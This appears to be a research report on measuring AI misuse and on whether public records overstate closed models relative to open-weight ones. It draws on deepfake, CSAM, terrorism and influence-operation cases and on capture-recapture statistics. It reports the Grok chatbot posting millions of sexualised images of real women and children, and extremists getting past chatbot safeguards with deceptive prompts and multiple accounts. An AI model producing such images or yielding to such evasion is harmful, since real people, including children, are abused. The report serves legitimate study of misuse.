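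Analysts can sometimes tell which model made an image, because the file may contain data naming the model, the software and any add-on files, although offenders can remove this data. Shared add-on files provide further evidence. In December 2025 the Foundation's analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum, some trained to produce likenesses of known victims. A study cited by Mai and colleagues found that public model-hosting sites carried 35,000 variants capable of making non-consensual intimate images of particular people.

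Counts of models usually measure capability and not use, as with the Ollama hosts. Image generators intended for producing CSAM are a partial exception, because the model itself can be illegal. Mai and colleagues explain that in England and Wales the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute one. Someone who trains such a model on pictures of a real victim has therefore committed a crime and done harm before generating any images, and an analyst who finds the file has found a case of misuse.

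For this type of harm, the record could overrepresent either closed or open-weight models, depending on the source. Reports to NCMEC come from companies, so a researcher who used only those reports would conclude that closed models dominate. Using only evidence from forums and model-sharing sites would lead to the opposite conclusion, because people there mainly discuss open-weight models.

Outsiders' records can over-represent open-weight models even if outsiders miss most open-weight misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation says it cannot see a substantial proportion of AI-generated CSAM, which is on offline devices and encrypted networks. Its hotline may miss the great majority of cases involving self-hosted models and still be more likely to find such a case than an equivalent one on a closed service.

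Victims report some of the material themselves. The Foundation and the charity Childline run Report Remove, a service for children whose sexual images are online. It received 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Children can recognise a faked picture of themselves whichever model made it, so this route detects misuse of closed and open-weight models fairly evenly. But they will rarely know the name of the model, so their reports are poor evidence of which kind was used.

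### The images made with Grok

The clearest case of outsiders exposing misuse of a closed model began in late December 2025. Users of the social network X publicly asked the Grok chatbot to alter real photographs of women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results as replies. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported an estimate, based on data from X, that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

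The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made its own estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had posted publicly. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million Grok had posted, and classified them with the help of AI. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, around 23,000 of which depicted children.

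The sample was large enough to make the first number quite precise, apart from any classification errors. The estimate for children is rougher because it corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 18,000 and 28,000.

Few other estimates of AI misuse have such a sound basis, because outsiders seldom have a complete list of a model's outputs to sample from. They had one here only because Grok was replying in public. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The same company ran both, but outsiders could not sample the app's private outputs. Their ability to measure misuse of a closed model appears to depend heavily on whether its outputs are public.

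The case also shows that comparing numbers from different routes can mislead. The campaign group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days is nearly three times the 8,029 files that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed as criminal in all of 2025. These figures cannot show whether Grok, a closed model, produced more of this material in those 11 days than all open-weight models did in a year, because the first is an estimate for every image Grok posted, under a broad definition, and the second counts only files that analysts saw and judged illegal. The number of images that offenders made with self-hosted models in 2025 is unknown and could be far larger than either figure.

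### Terrorism cases from courts and interviews

Police can search a suspect's phone or computer, and what they find may become public in an indictment or at a trial. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly include logs of suspects' conversations with chatbots. Many of the known cases involve ChatGPT. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025 had used it to write a manifesto. Indian investigators reportedly concluded that the main suspect in a Delhi bombing that November had used it, along with YouTube, to learn about explosives, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*.

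The databases use court records as well as threat reports. One entry in the AI Incident Database draws on the indictment of a 16-year-old who burst into a police station in the Israeli city of Tira. Another, incident 1625, concerns a French suspect who allegedly discussed explosives with ChatGPT and who denies planning an attack. Both cases became public without a report from OpenAI.

The most systematic count is a tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit. The organisation's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with the practical side of terrorism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause these deaths, since some of the attackers could have found what they needed elsewhere.

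In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, notes that prosecutions come months or years after the conduct and include only cases that led to a charge. Security agencies withhold details of other cases. These gaps affect closed and open-weight models alike. If police seize a laptop with a self-hosted model, they may also find the prompts, provided the owner kept them. A chatbot account leaves a second copy with the provider, which gives investigators some advantage with closed models, though a smaller one than providers have when they search their own logs for misuse.

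For a field study in Nigeria, University of Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of two Boko Haram factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The study relied on these interviews rather than on devices or logs. The former members described using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews of past missions. Most earlier analysts had thought that jihadists were slow to adopt AI and used it largely for propaganda.

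Juelich told AFP that the groups had dedicated AI units and that foreign trainers had taught senior members to use chatbots (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). Members also got around safeguards with deceptive prompts and multiple accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It isn't clear how much of this the providers had noticed.

The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, all of which companies offer as online services. An interviewer can hear about a self-hosted model as easily as about a closed one, so the interviews could well have revealed it if Boko Haram had relied mainly on self-hosted models. This suggests that providers' logs don't fully explain the prominence of company-run chatbots in the record.

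The study covers only one movement, and the 27 people who left may not be typical of those who stayed. People may also remember a famous name better than an obscure one. DeepSeek's models can be downloaded, so a fighter who recalls using "DeepSeek" could have used the company's chatbot or a copy someone else was running.

Researchers who monitor extremist channels on Telegram have seen supporters of such groups exchange prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, DW reports. Some CSAM forums, by contrast, may ban members for trying a cloud-based model. Preferences for closed or open-weight models differ between groups of offenders, so the share of closed models among terrorists can't be used to estimate their share among people who make abuse imagery.

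### Which harms depend on what providers disclose

Some misuse leaves nothing for outsiders to find. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). There was no victim to complain and no image in circulation. If the scientists had used a self-hosted model, the public would probably have learned of it only through an informant, an intelligence service or an attack.

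Outsiders can see more of most other harms, but often only in part. A company whose files have been stolen knows about the theft but may never find out that AI wrote the code used in it. The table shows separately whether outsiders can see the harm and whether they can tell that AI was involved, because a case can count for or against closed models only if both are known.

| Type of misuse | Can outsiders find the harm? | Can they name the model? |
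|---|---|---|
| Early work on biological weapons | Rarely | Rarely |
| Hacking | Often | Mainly when the malware calls a model |
| Covert influence operations | Sometimes, from the accounts and posts | Rarely |
| Fraud with cloned voices or faces | Often, through victims | Rarely |
| Terrorist plots | Often after an arrest or attack | Often, from devices or testimony |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Often, through victims or public posts | Sometimes, as with Grok |
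| Synthetic CSAM | Sometimes, through hotlines and police | Sometimes, from files and forums |

These ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and every row will have exceptions. They imply that provider disclosure matters most for biological misuse, hacking and influence operations, which are also among the main subjects of threat reports. For those harms, a shortage of open-weight cases in the record is very weak evidence that few exist. For fraud, providers are needed mainly to identify the model, so the bias is more likely to appear as entries with the model marked "unknown" than as missing entries.

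Public records of AI misuse for terrorism, sexual deepfakes and synthetic CSAM depend much less on providers. Even so, a provider may know of a case long before anyone else. After a mass shooting at a school in British Columbia in February 2026, it emerged that ChatGPT had flagged violent conversations by the attacker and that OpenAI had allegedly not alerted the police. Without the shooting, the flagged conversations would most likely have stayed in OpenAI's files. A similar conversation with a self-hosted model would not have been flagged at all.

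## Whether heavier use or greater capability explains the difference

Closed models could appear more often than open-weight models in public records of misuse even if every case were equally easy to find. People may use closed models more, closed models may help offenders more, or offenders may choose them because they are familiar and easy to use. Any of these would mean that closed models actually account for more misuse. Reporting bias could still exist, but the difference could be explained without it.

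### How use divides between closed and open-weight models

Heavier use is the simplest explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that closed models have 70% of all use and 68% of recorded cases. Dividing each group's share of cases by its share of use gives 0.97 for closed models (68 ÷ 70) and 1.07 for open-weight models (32 ÷ 30), so closed models have about 0.9 times as many recorded cases per unit of use as open-weight models.

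That result would be consistent with either no reporting bias or a lot of it, because the 0.9 reflects both how often people misuse each kind of model and how visible the misuse is. If closed-model cases were 6.3 times as likely to be recorded, as in the earlier invented example, people would be misusing closed models only about a seventh as often as open-weight models per unit of use. This is conceivable, since closed models refuse many harmful requests and open-weight models with their safeguards removed refuse few.

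Until recently, 70% was a realistic figure for closed models' share of use in one part of the market. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from developers' software to models from dozens of companies. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion of these tokens, found that closed models from outside China handled 70% on average, and that open-weight models had reached about a third by late 2025.

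Open-weight models have since overtaken closed models in token volume on two gateways, OpenRouter and Vercel. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, though closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. On Vercel, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, according to its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and reached 56% by August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

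The table shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. The shares of use are real data, but the last column uses the invented record, in which closed models account for 68% of cases.

| Measure of use | Closed share | Recorded cases per unit of use, closed ÷ open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, tokens, April 2026 | 89% | 0.3 |
| Vercel, tokens, August 2026 | 44% | 2.7 |
| Vercel, spending, July 2026 | About 91% | 0.2 |
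| OpenRouter, tokens, week of 1 December 2025 | 69% | 1.0 |
| OpenRouter, tokens, week of 23 November 2026 | 22% | 7.5 |
| OpenRouter, spending, late 2026 | About 75% | 0.7 |

Closed models appear heavily overrepresented relative to their use if use is measured by OpenRouter's latest token count, but somewhat underrepresented if it is measured by spending on the same platform. On Vercel's gateway, the token figure rises tenfold in four months even though the public record of misuse does not change.

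Tokens are a poor measure of the opportunity for most kinds of misuse. In November 2026, software agents accounted for 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter but only 21% of the requests. Agentic requests are large because an agent resends earlier instructions and files to the model at each step. OpenRouter found that the average agentic request in October contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a human one. A hacker who sets an agent to work on a company's network may well use millions of tokens, whereas someone who wants a love letter for a romance scam needs a few hundred. For fraud, the number of people or requests would be a better denominator. Open-weight models have gained in requests too. In August 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google to lead OpenRouter in weekly requests, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

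### Use that the figures leave out

OpenRouter says that it "isn't the whole market". On the closed side, its largest omission is probably people who use a company's own app. Mengesha and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025, and conversations in the app don't pass through an independent gateway. Businesses also buy a lot of AI directly from developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for over 80% of deployments.

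Gateway data also leave out self-hosted models, because a model on the user's own computer needs no gateway. This overstates the closed share, but leaving out apps understates it, and nobody knows which error is larger. Spending figures miss self-hosted use too, since people can usually download an open-weight model for free.

The open-weight use that gateways measure is therefore hosted use, which a company could log. Its rapid growth is weak evidence of how much misuse goes unobserved. The growth may even narrow the difference in detection between closed and open-weight models, because people who once would have needed their own hardware can now send requests to a host, and some hosts look for misuse.

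Surveys can in principle reach people who run their own models. Mozilla found that 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But a developer who calls a hosted DeepSeek model and one who runs the same model on a laptop would both count as using open models. The percentages also count someone who tried a model once the same as someone who runs it all day. Offenders are unlikely to answer such a survey honestly, if they answer it at all.

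Download counts describe the mix of open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This is useful for studying openness, but closed models have no equivalent count, so downloads can't be turned into a share of all AI use. Downloads are hard to compare even among open-weight models, because the models vary so much in size. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) noted in *Beyond the Binary* that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

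A company whose gateway carries requests to both closed and open-weight models could test whether heavier use explains the record. It could apply one classifier to all the requests and compare the number flagged per million for each kind of model, which would hold detection roughly constant. If people misused both kinds at about the same rate on the gateway, but closed models had five times as many published cases per unit of use, heavier use could not be the reason. The test would cover only hosted models, however, and people who self-host may behave quite differently.

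The sudden change in market share provides another test. If misuse were proportional to token use on OpenRouter and every case were equally visible, the odds that a recorded case from that traffic involved a closed model would have fallen about eightfold in a year, from 2.2 to 0.28. Any such change would take time to appear in the records, because entries are often dated months after the harm began. If threat reports and databases still consist mostly of closed-model cases in late 2027, it will be hard to attribute this to use on the gateways, although use of the apps could still explain some of it.

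### Whether closed models help offenders more

The most capable models are still closed, but the gap is small. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its index, the gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In 2024, Epoch put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

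Other measures give a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests may better indicate how the models perform on an offender's unfamiliar problem.

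A lag of this size should matter only for misuse that is close to the limit of what AI can do. Mozilla compared models on software tasks, using the time each task takes people as the measure of its length. Both closed and open-weight models could complete tasks of under eight hours, and neither could reliably complete tasks of more than twelve, so closed models had an advantage only between eight and twelve hours. Those limits will have moved since September, but there is probably still some difficult work that only closed models can do, and a much larger amount of easier work that both can do.

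Most of the misuse in threat reports looks like easier work. The Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, and the Russian operators who set up a fake research centre used ChatGPT to forge documents. A good open-weight model could have done either. Mengesha and colleagues' review of the evidence on cyberattacks likewise found that attackers in 2024 had used ChatGPT and Gemini mainly to speed up work they could already do. Greater capability doesn't explain why closed models account for more of these cases.

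Capability is a better explanation for the most ambitious hacking. The attackers who used Claude Code for a largely automated espionage campaign in 2025 may have had no open-weight model that could do the job as well. If capability were the whole explanation, similar attacks with open-weight models should have started to appear some months later, and there are signs of this. The automated attack system that Google described in November 2026 combined frontier models with locally hosted ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which an open-weight model turned published security fixes into working exploits.

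A more capable model isn't always more useful to an offender, because it may refuse to help. Someone who wants malware or an abuse image may prefer a weaker model that complies. Offenders also have to trick a closed model again whenever the provider improves its safeguards, whereas they only have to alter an open-weight model once.

Capability can also add to reporting bias. Anthropic selects cases partly for their novelty, and an offender with the best available model is more likely to do something new. Even if hackers used closed and open-weight models equally often, closed models might therefore account for more of the cases that companies and journalists think worth describing. Researchers could try to separate this bias from a real difference by comparing routine misuse, such as phishing emails, with misuse at the limit of AI's abilities. If closed models led only in the difficult cases,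 and that lead faded a few months after each new release, this would suggest that capability was the cause. A lead of the same size in routine cases would need another explanation.

### Which models offenders choose

Ease of use may explain the difference. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says that closed models "are designed to be easy to use" and that many are free or cheap, while running an open-weight model locally can take a lot of computing power and expertise. The paper is about researchers, but the same point applies to criminals.

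Professional developers have these problems too. Of the 1,411 developers who answered Mozilla's question about obstacles to using open models, 27% cited infrastructure or computing costs and 23% cited the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and has an interest in blaming the tools rather than the models, but the ranking is plausible. A teenager who wants to write a manifesto is likely to find deployment harder than a software engineer does.

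However, ease of use differs mostly between company-run services and self-hosted models, not between closed and open-weight models. DeepSeek's chatbot is about as easy to use as ChatGPT. If offenders simply wanted convenience, there should be plenty of misuse of open-weight models on company-run services, where the company could see it. DeepSeek publishes no threat reports, so the lack of such cases in the record isn't good evidence that they are rare.

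The evidence on which models offenders choose differs by crime. The former Boko Haram members named only chatbots that companies offer as services, which fits with people using what is familiar and convenient. Members of some forums for child sexual abuse material avoid cloud-based models and run their own despite the extra trouble. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents. They attribute the growth in fake nude images to video tools that spread through open models and to some commercial providers with weak safeguards, but they don't estimate what share of cases each accounts for.

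No one else seems to have a good estimate either. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that systematic data on the prevalence of AI-generated content in crime remain limited. It attributes much of the growing evidence on cyberattacks to security analyses by AI companies. Those analyses can show that attackers use closed models, but citing them as proof that attackers prefer closed models would be circular, because the companies mostly looked at their own models.

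The same preference can also raise both the amount of misuse on closed models and the proportion of it that is detected. People who pick the best-known chatbot out of habit are probably less careful than people who set up their own model. They may use their real name, pay with their own card and keep the conversation history.

Cases discovered independently of providers would help to separate the two effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that closed models appeared in 60% of the AI-assisted frauds that police found on seized devices, but in 90% of all those recorded. The odds that a case involved a closed model would be 1.5 to 1 on the devices and 9 to 1 in the record, and the sixfold difference would roughly measure how much provider detection and publication had raised those odds. If the two percentages were about the same, offenders' preferences would be the better explanation. Police,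 like providers, tend to catch careless people, so the comparison would probably understate the use of self-hosted models.

### Measuring harm against exposure

To separate a rise in harm from a rise in use, Mengesha and colleagues start with a question in a fixed form: among specified subjects exposed to a specified opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? In their study of chatbots and self-harm, for example, the subjects are conversations with US users, the opportunity is a request for support, and the harmful event is a bad response.

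The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence. Figures taken directly from an authoritative source get the highest grade, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, then ranges suggested by experts. The analyst should give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The weaker of the harm and exposure grades determines the confidence in the result.

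For the chatbot example, the researchers started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to an estimate of all US chatbot users, which grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% for the rest of the year.

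| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The researchers classify this fall in the harmful share as "mitigating", but with a weight of only 59%. They put 32% on the data being too uncertain to classify and 10% on the problem getting worse in both respects.

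The result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results and on the assumption that they apply to Gemini, Character.AI and the rest, despite the longer list of sources. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so errors in the number of users largely cancel out when they divide harm by exposure. If there had been twice as many users in both years, the answer would still be 0.56. The researchers set the weights as if errors in harm and exposure were independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty about user numbers and may understate the uncertainty about the tests.

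Applying the method to closed and open-weight models would take at least two such questions, one for each kind. For closed models, a provider could supply both numbers from its logs. Self-hosted models have no equivalent of the 0.15% or the number of weekly users, and experts' estimates might well differ by more than a factor of 100. If they did, it would be more honest to give no estimate for self-hosted models.

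### Why the method fails for cyberattacks and deepfake scams

The paper's appendices show why neither cyberattacks nor deepfake scams gave a usable result. For cyberattacks, the researchers asked how many large financial organisations targeted by AI-enabled attacks suffered a data breach as a result. In Verizon's data, breaches at large organisations fell from 117 to 50 between the two years. But breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and the organisation's size was unknown in most cases, so the fall may be noise.

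None of the sources recorded whether the attackers had used AI, so the researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attackers had. This may be reasonable, but it turns a count of AI-enabled breaches into a count of breaches, which cannot be used to compare one kind of model with another. The researchers also had no estimate of exposure, because it would have to include every attack that failed or went unnoticed.

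Data on victims are better for deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the true number involving AI is much higher, and cite research suggesting that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. The AI Incident Database was of little help in estimating the total, because its 21 matching entries for 2025 represent between 23 and 970,166 victims, depending on how one reads them.

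The denominator was again the main obstacle. The researchers needed the number of people whom scammers had approached with a deepfake, but the best figure they could find was the number of US adults who use the internet. That figure has been stable since 2023, so dividing by it would only reproduce the trend in complaints. They thought exposure was probably growing faster than harm, but they were not confident enough to classify the trend.

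Accidents are easier to study because the people responsible for the system usually keep track of its use. According to the same paper, reported crashes involving self-driving cars in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance they drove more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Car companies have reason to publish how far their cars have driven, but fraudsters don't publish how many people they have called, and their failed calls may go unrecorded. Fraudsters can also change their methods when one stops working.

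### When stable biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out in trends, so trends seem usable despite the missing numbers. A comparison of closed and open-weight models can be valid even if a bias changes over time, as long as it affects both kinds equally.

If growing press interest triples the chance that misuse of either closed or open-weight models is recorded, both counts will overstate the growth in misuse, but the ratio between them won't change. The comparison becomes misleading when a change affects only one kind of model, as better monitoring by providers does. If a new classifier doubles the chance that a provider detects misuse of its closed model, while the chance for self-hosted models stays the same, the recorded ratio of closed-model to open-weight cases will double even if nobody changes their behaviour.

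The insurance report by Trout and colleagues illustrates the problem. To find out whether incidents were growing more slowly than AI use, they built an index of each for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as account bans and reports to NCMEC. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80% over the period.

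They acknowledge that a company that invests more in detection finds and discloses more violations. This inflates the number of recorded incidents, so the true rate of misuse may have fallen even further than the recorded rate. OpenAI's moderation actions rose by a factor of 5.1 between 2024 and 2025 while messages rose by a factor of 5.8, so violations per message appear to have fallen by about 12%. If OpenAI had also become 1.5 times as good at catching violations (an invented figure), the real fall would be about 41%. The same error would bias a comparison with open-weight models by making closed-model misuse seem to grow faster than it did.

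Trout and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database gains entries as public attention to AI grows, but they suspect a much stronger effect in the other direction, because the press covers a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine. The database would then understate the growth in harm while the companies' figures overstate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

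The researchers checked their result by leaving out one or two data series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of series, but the 45 results aren't independent tests because they reuse the same nine series. The ratio rose sharply in the one exception, which left out the database and the lawsuits and kept only the companies' disclosures. The researchers attribute this partly to missing data for 2023. It still shows how unreliable a trend becomes when providers are the only source, as is nearly the case for many kinds of language model misuse.

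A single company decision can distort a data series. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared ChatGPT links discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues could exclude them because OpenAI had listed the links separately. The effects of an improved classifier aren't listed separately, which also makes the rise in risk ratings among the 832 banned Claude accounts hard to interpret.

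The usage index also excludes business spending on models that companies run in-house, and its user numbers cover only Gemini and ChatGPT. But the lawsuits in the incident index include cases about Llama and Stable Diffusion. The ratio of incidents to use can therefore count harm from open-weight models while omitting much of their use.

A provider could measure the trend more reliably by running one unchanged classifier over random samples of conversations from each year. It would have to save each year's samples at the time, because a company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't run this year's classifier on last year's conversations.

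## Estimating the cases that were never recorded

A provider that runs the same classifier on samples from each year can track misuse of its own service, but it learns little about unrecorded cases elsewhere. Statisticians who study wildlife, disease and crime have several methods for estimating what a record leaves out. Some methods estimate a total, which requires strong assumptions. Others give only a range, or the amount of bias that would overturn a conclusion. These are more useful at present for comparing closed and open-weight models, because nobody has the lists of cases needed for a trustworthy total.

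### Two lists and their overlap

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Suppose that a provider lists 40 cases of misuse, the police list 30, and 6 cases are on both lists. The provider has found 6 of the police's 30 cases, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all cases, its list of 40 implies a total of 200:

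40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The two lists contain 64 different cases, so by this estimate 136 cases are on neither. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. Chance could easily have produced an overlap of 4 or 8 instead, and the estimated total would then be 300 or 150.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a case's chance of being on the other. It also assumes that at least one list is equally likely to include each case, that the analyst matches cases correctly, and that both lists cover the same period and kind of misuse. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a paper on deaths at work in Norway, nobody can directly test whether the lists are independent or whether all cases are equally likely to appear.

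### When lists share cases or avoid them

If the people who compile one list copy from the other, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. For example, if the provider adds ten cases from the police's list to its own, its list grows to 50 and the overlap to 16, so the estimate falls from 200 to 94, although the true number of cases hasn't changed.

AI companies and outside investigators often pass cases to one another. OpenAI began investigating a Russian influence operation after reading a threat report by Meta, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024). OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an Iranian case in which Microsoft had already reported some of the websites, and Meta confirmed a link to an Instagram account after OpenAI shared information. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the investigative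 project All Eyes on Wagner. Because of this sharing, the overlap between the companies' and investigators' lists of cases is a poor guide to how many cases they all missed.

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls people "precaptured" if one source has referred them to another. In its simulation of 200,000 people, two of the three lists referred people to the third, and a model that treated the lists as independent estimated a population of only 154,400.

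Using more lists doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same researchers had records of 192,551 problem drug users in England from drug treatment, arrests and probation. Four statistical models fitted these data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing between models selected the one with the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible. Jones and colleagues recommend working out how each source gets its cases before choosing a model. For AI misuse, this would mean finding out which sources learned of cases from each other.

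Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimated total too high. A provider may specialise in hackers and a hotline in abuse images, so few cases appear on both lists even if each covers its own field well. A third list can help reveal the problem. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, three pairs of lists gave totals of 958, 814 and 766 for the same group of breast cancer cases. A test showed that patients on one of the two lists that gave 958 were less likely to be on the other. The researchers combined those two lists into one and then estimated a total of about 803.

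Matching is harder for AI misuse than for patients, because offenders rarely appear under their own names. Anthropic labels groups with codes such as GTG-20006, OpenAI makes up names such as "Stop News", and security companies have their own systems. Overlooking one of the six matches in the first example raises the estimate from 200 to 240. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* compared police records with a hospital registry, and the choice of matching rule affected the results much more than differences in which deaths each source tended to record.

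### A test with a known answer

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on AI agents' actions in a system that also kept a complete count. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and two logs lost some of them in outages. Estimates from those two logs alone were on average 54 actions too low, and the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so their overlap gave little information about what was missing from both.

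Theodoro got much better results by adding a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run. The interval then contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 that Theodoro had set aside because of technical problems. Lists from two AI companies are more like the two logs, since both companies miss self-hosted models and are likely to miss the same careful offenders. A list from victims or the police is more like the record of the end state, because it starts from the harm.

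The way records were matched also affected the estimates. In a separate experiment, Theodoro matched records by what each action did instead of by an exact identifier. In one of the two environments, the interval then contained the true count 40% of the time, compared with 95% for exact matching, and there was no sign of the problem in the output.

### Cases that cannot appear on a provider's list

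A self-hosted case cannot appear on a provider's list unless the offender also uses the provider's service. The next example, again with invented numbers, has 100 closed-model cases and 300 self-hosted ones. The provider finds 40% of the closed-model cases. Outsiders find 20% of the closed-model cases and 5% of the self-hosted ones.

| | Closed | Self-hosted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 300 | 400 |
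| Provider's list | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Outsiders' list | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| On both lists | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The usual calculation gives 40 × 35 / 8 = 175, less than half the true total. All 225 missing cases are self-hosted. The overlap contains only closed-model cases, so it can show only how often outsiders find those, which is 20% (8 of 40). The formula applies the same rate to the 15 self-hosted cases, giving an estimate of 75 instead of 300.

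The estimated total would be right if outsiders found self-hosted cases as easily as closed-model ones, but an analyst measuring the bias can't assume that. Adding a second provider's list wouldn't help, because it would also contain no self-hosted cases.

Pairing a provider's list with an outside one can still be useful for closed models. If outsiders can identify the model used in each of their cases, the estimate for the closed column is 40 × 20 / 8 = 100, which is correct. The provider could then calculate that it had found 40% of the misuse of its own model. No provider has published such an estimate, though it would be one of the most useful figures in a threat report.

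A large estimate of missing cases doesn't show that the method has counted the cases that no log recorded. In another of Theodoro's experiments, agents performed 86% of their actions through a tool, and no log recorded the individual steps taken with it. The estimate almost always included some missing actions, but it also did when the agents didn't have that tool.

### The actor that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported

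One influence operator appears in reports by two AI companies. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a network that often praised Azerbaijan and used OpenAI's models to write comments for X and Facebook. OpenAI identified around 150 matching accounts on the two sites. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation on its own service. That October, Nimmo and colleagues reported that it was linked to the same actor and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection.

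Capture-recapture needs overlaps between lists, and A2Z is one only if the unit of counting is the actor. If the unit is the operation, A2Z's two entries are separate cases. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, and Anthropic's first two reports of that year described about 14 cases. If A2Z is the only match, the estimate is 40 × 14 / 1 = 560 actors. A second match, listed under another name, would halve that, so the estimate is too fragile to be worth publishing.

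The two lists may not be independent in this case either. OpenAI disrupted the network in early June 2024, and the accounts it had identified went quiet. Some began posting again in late August, and a few of their posts appeared to have been generated by a non-OpenAI model. If the ban pushed the operator towards Claude, being on OpenAI's list made the operator more likely to end up on Anthropic's. OpenAI didn't say which model had generated the new posts, and it may have been an open-weight one. Nimmo has said investigators get "just a glimpse" of how offenders use a particular model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*.

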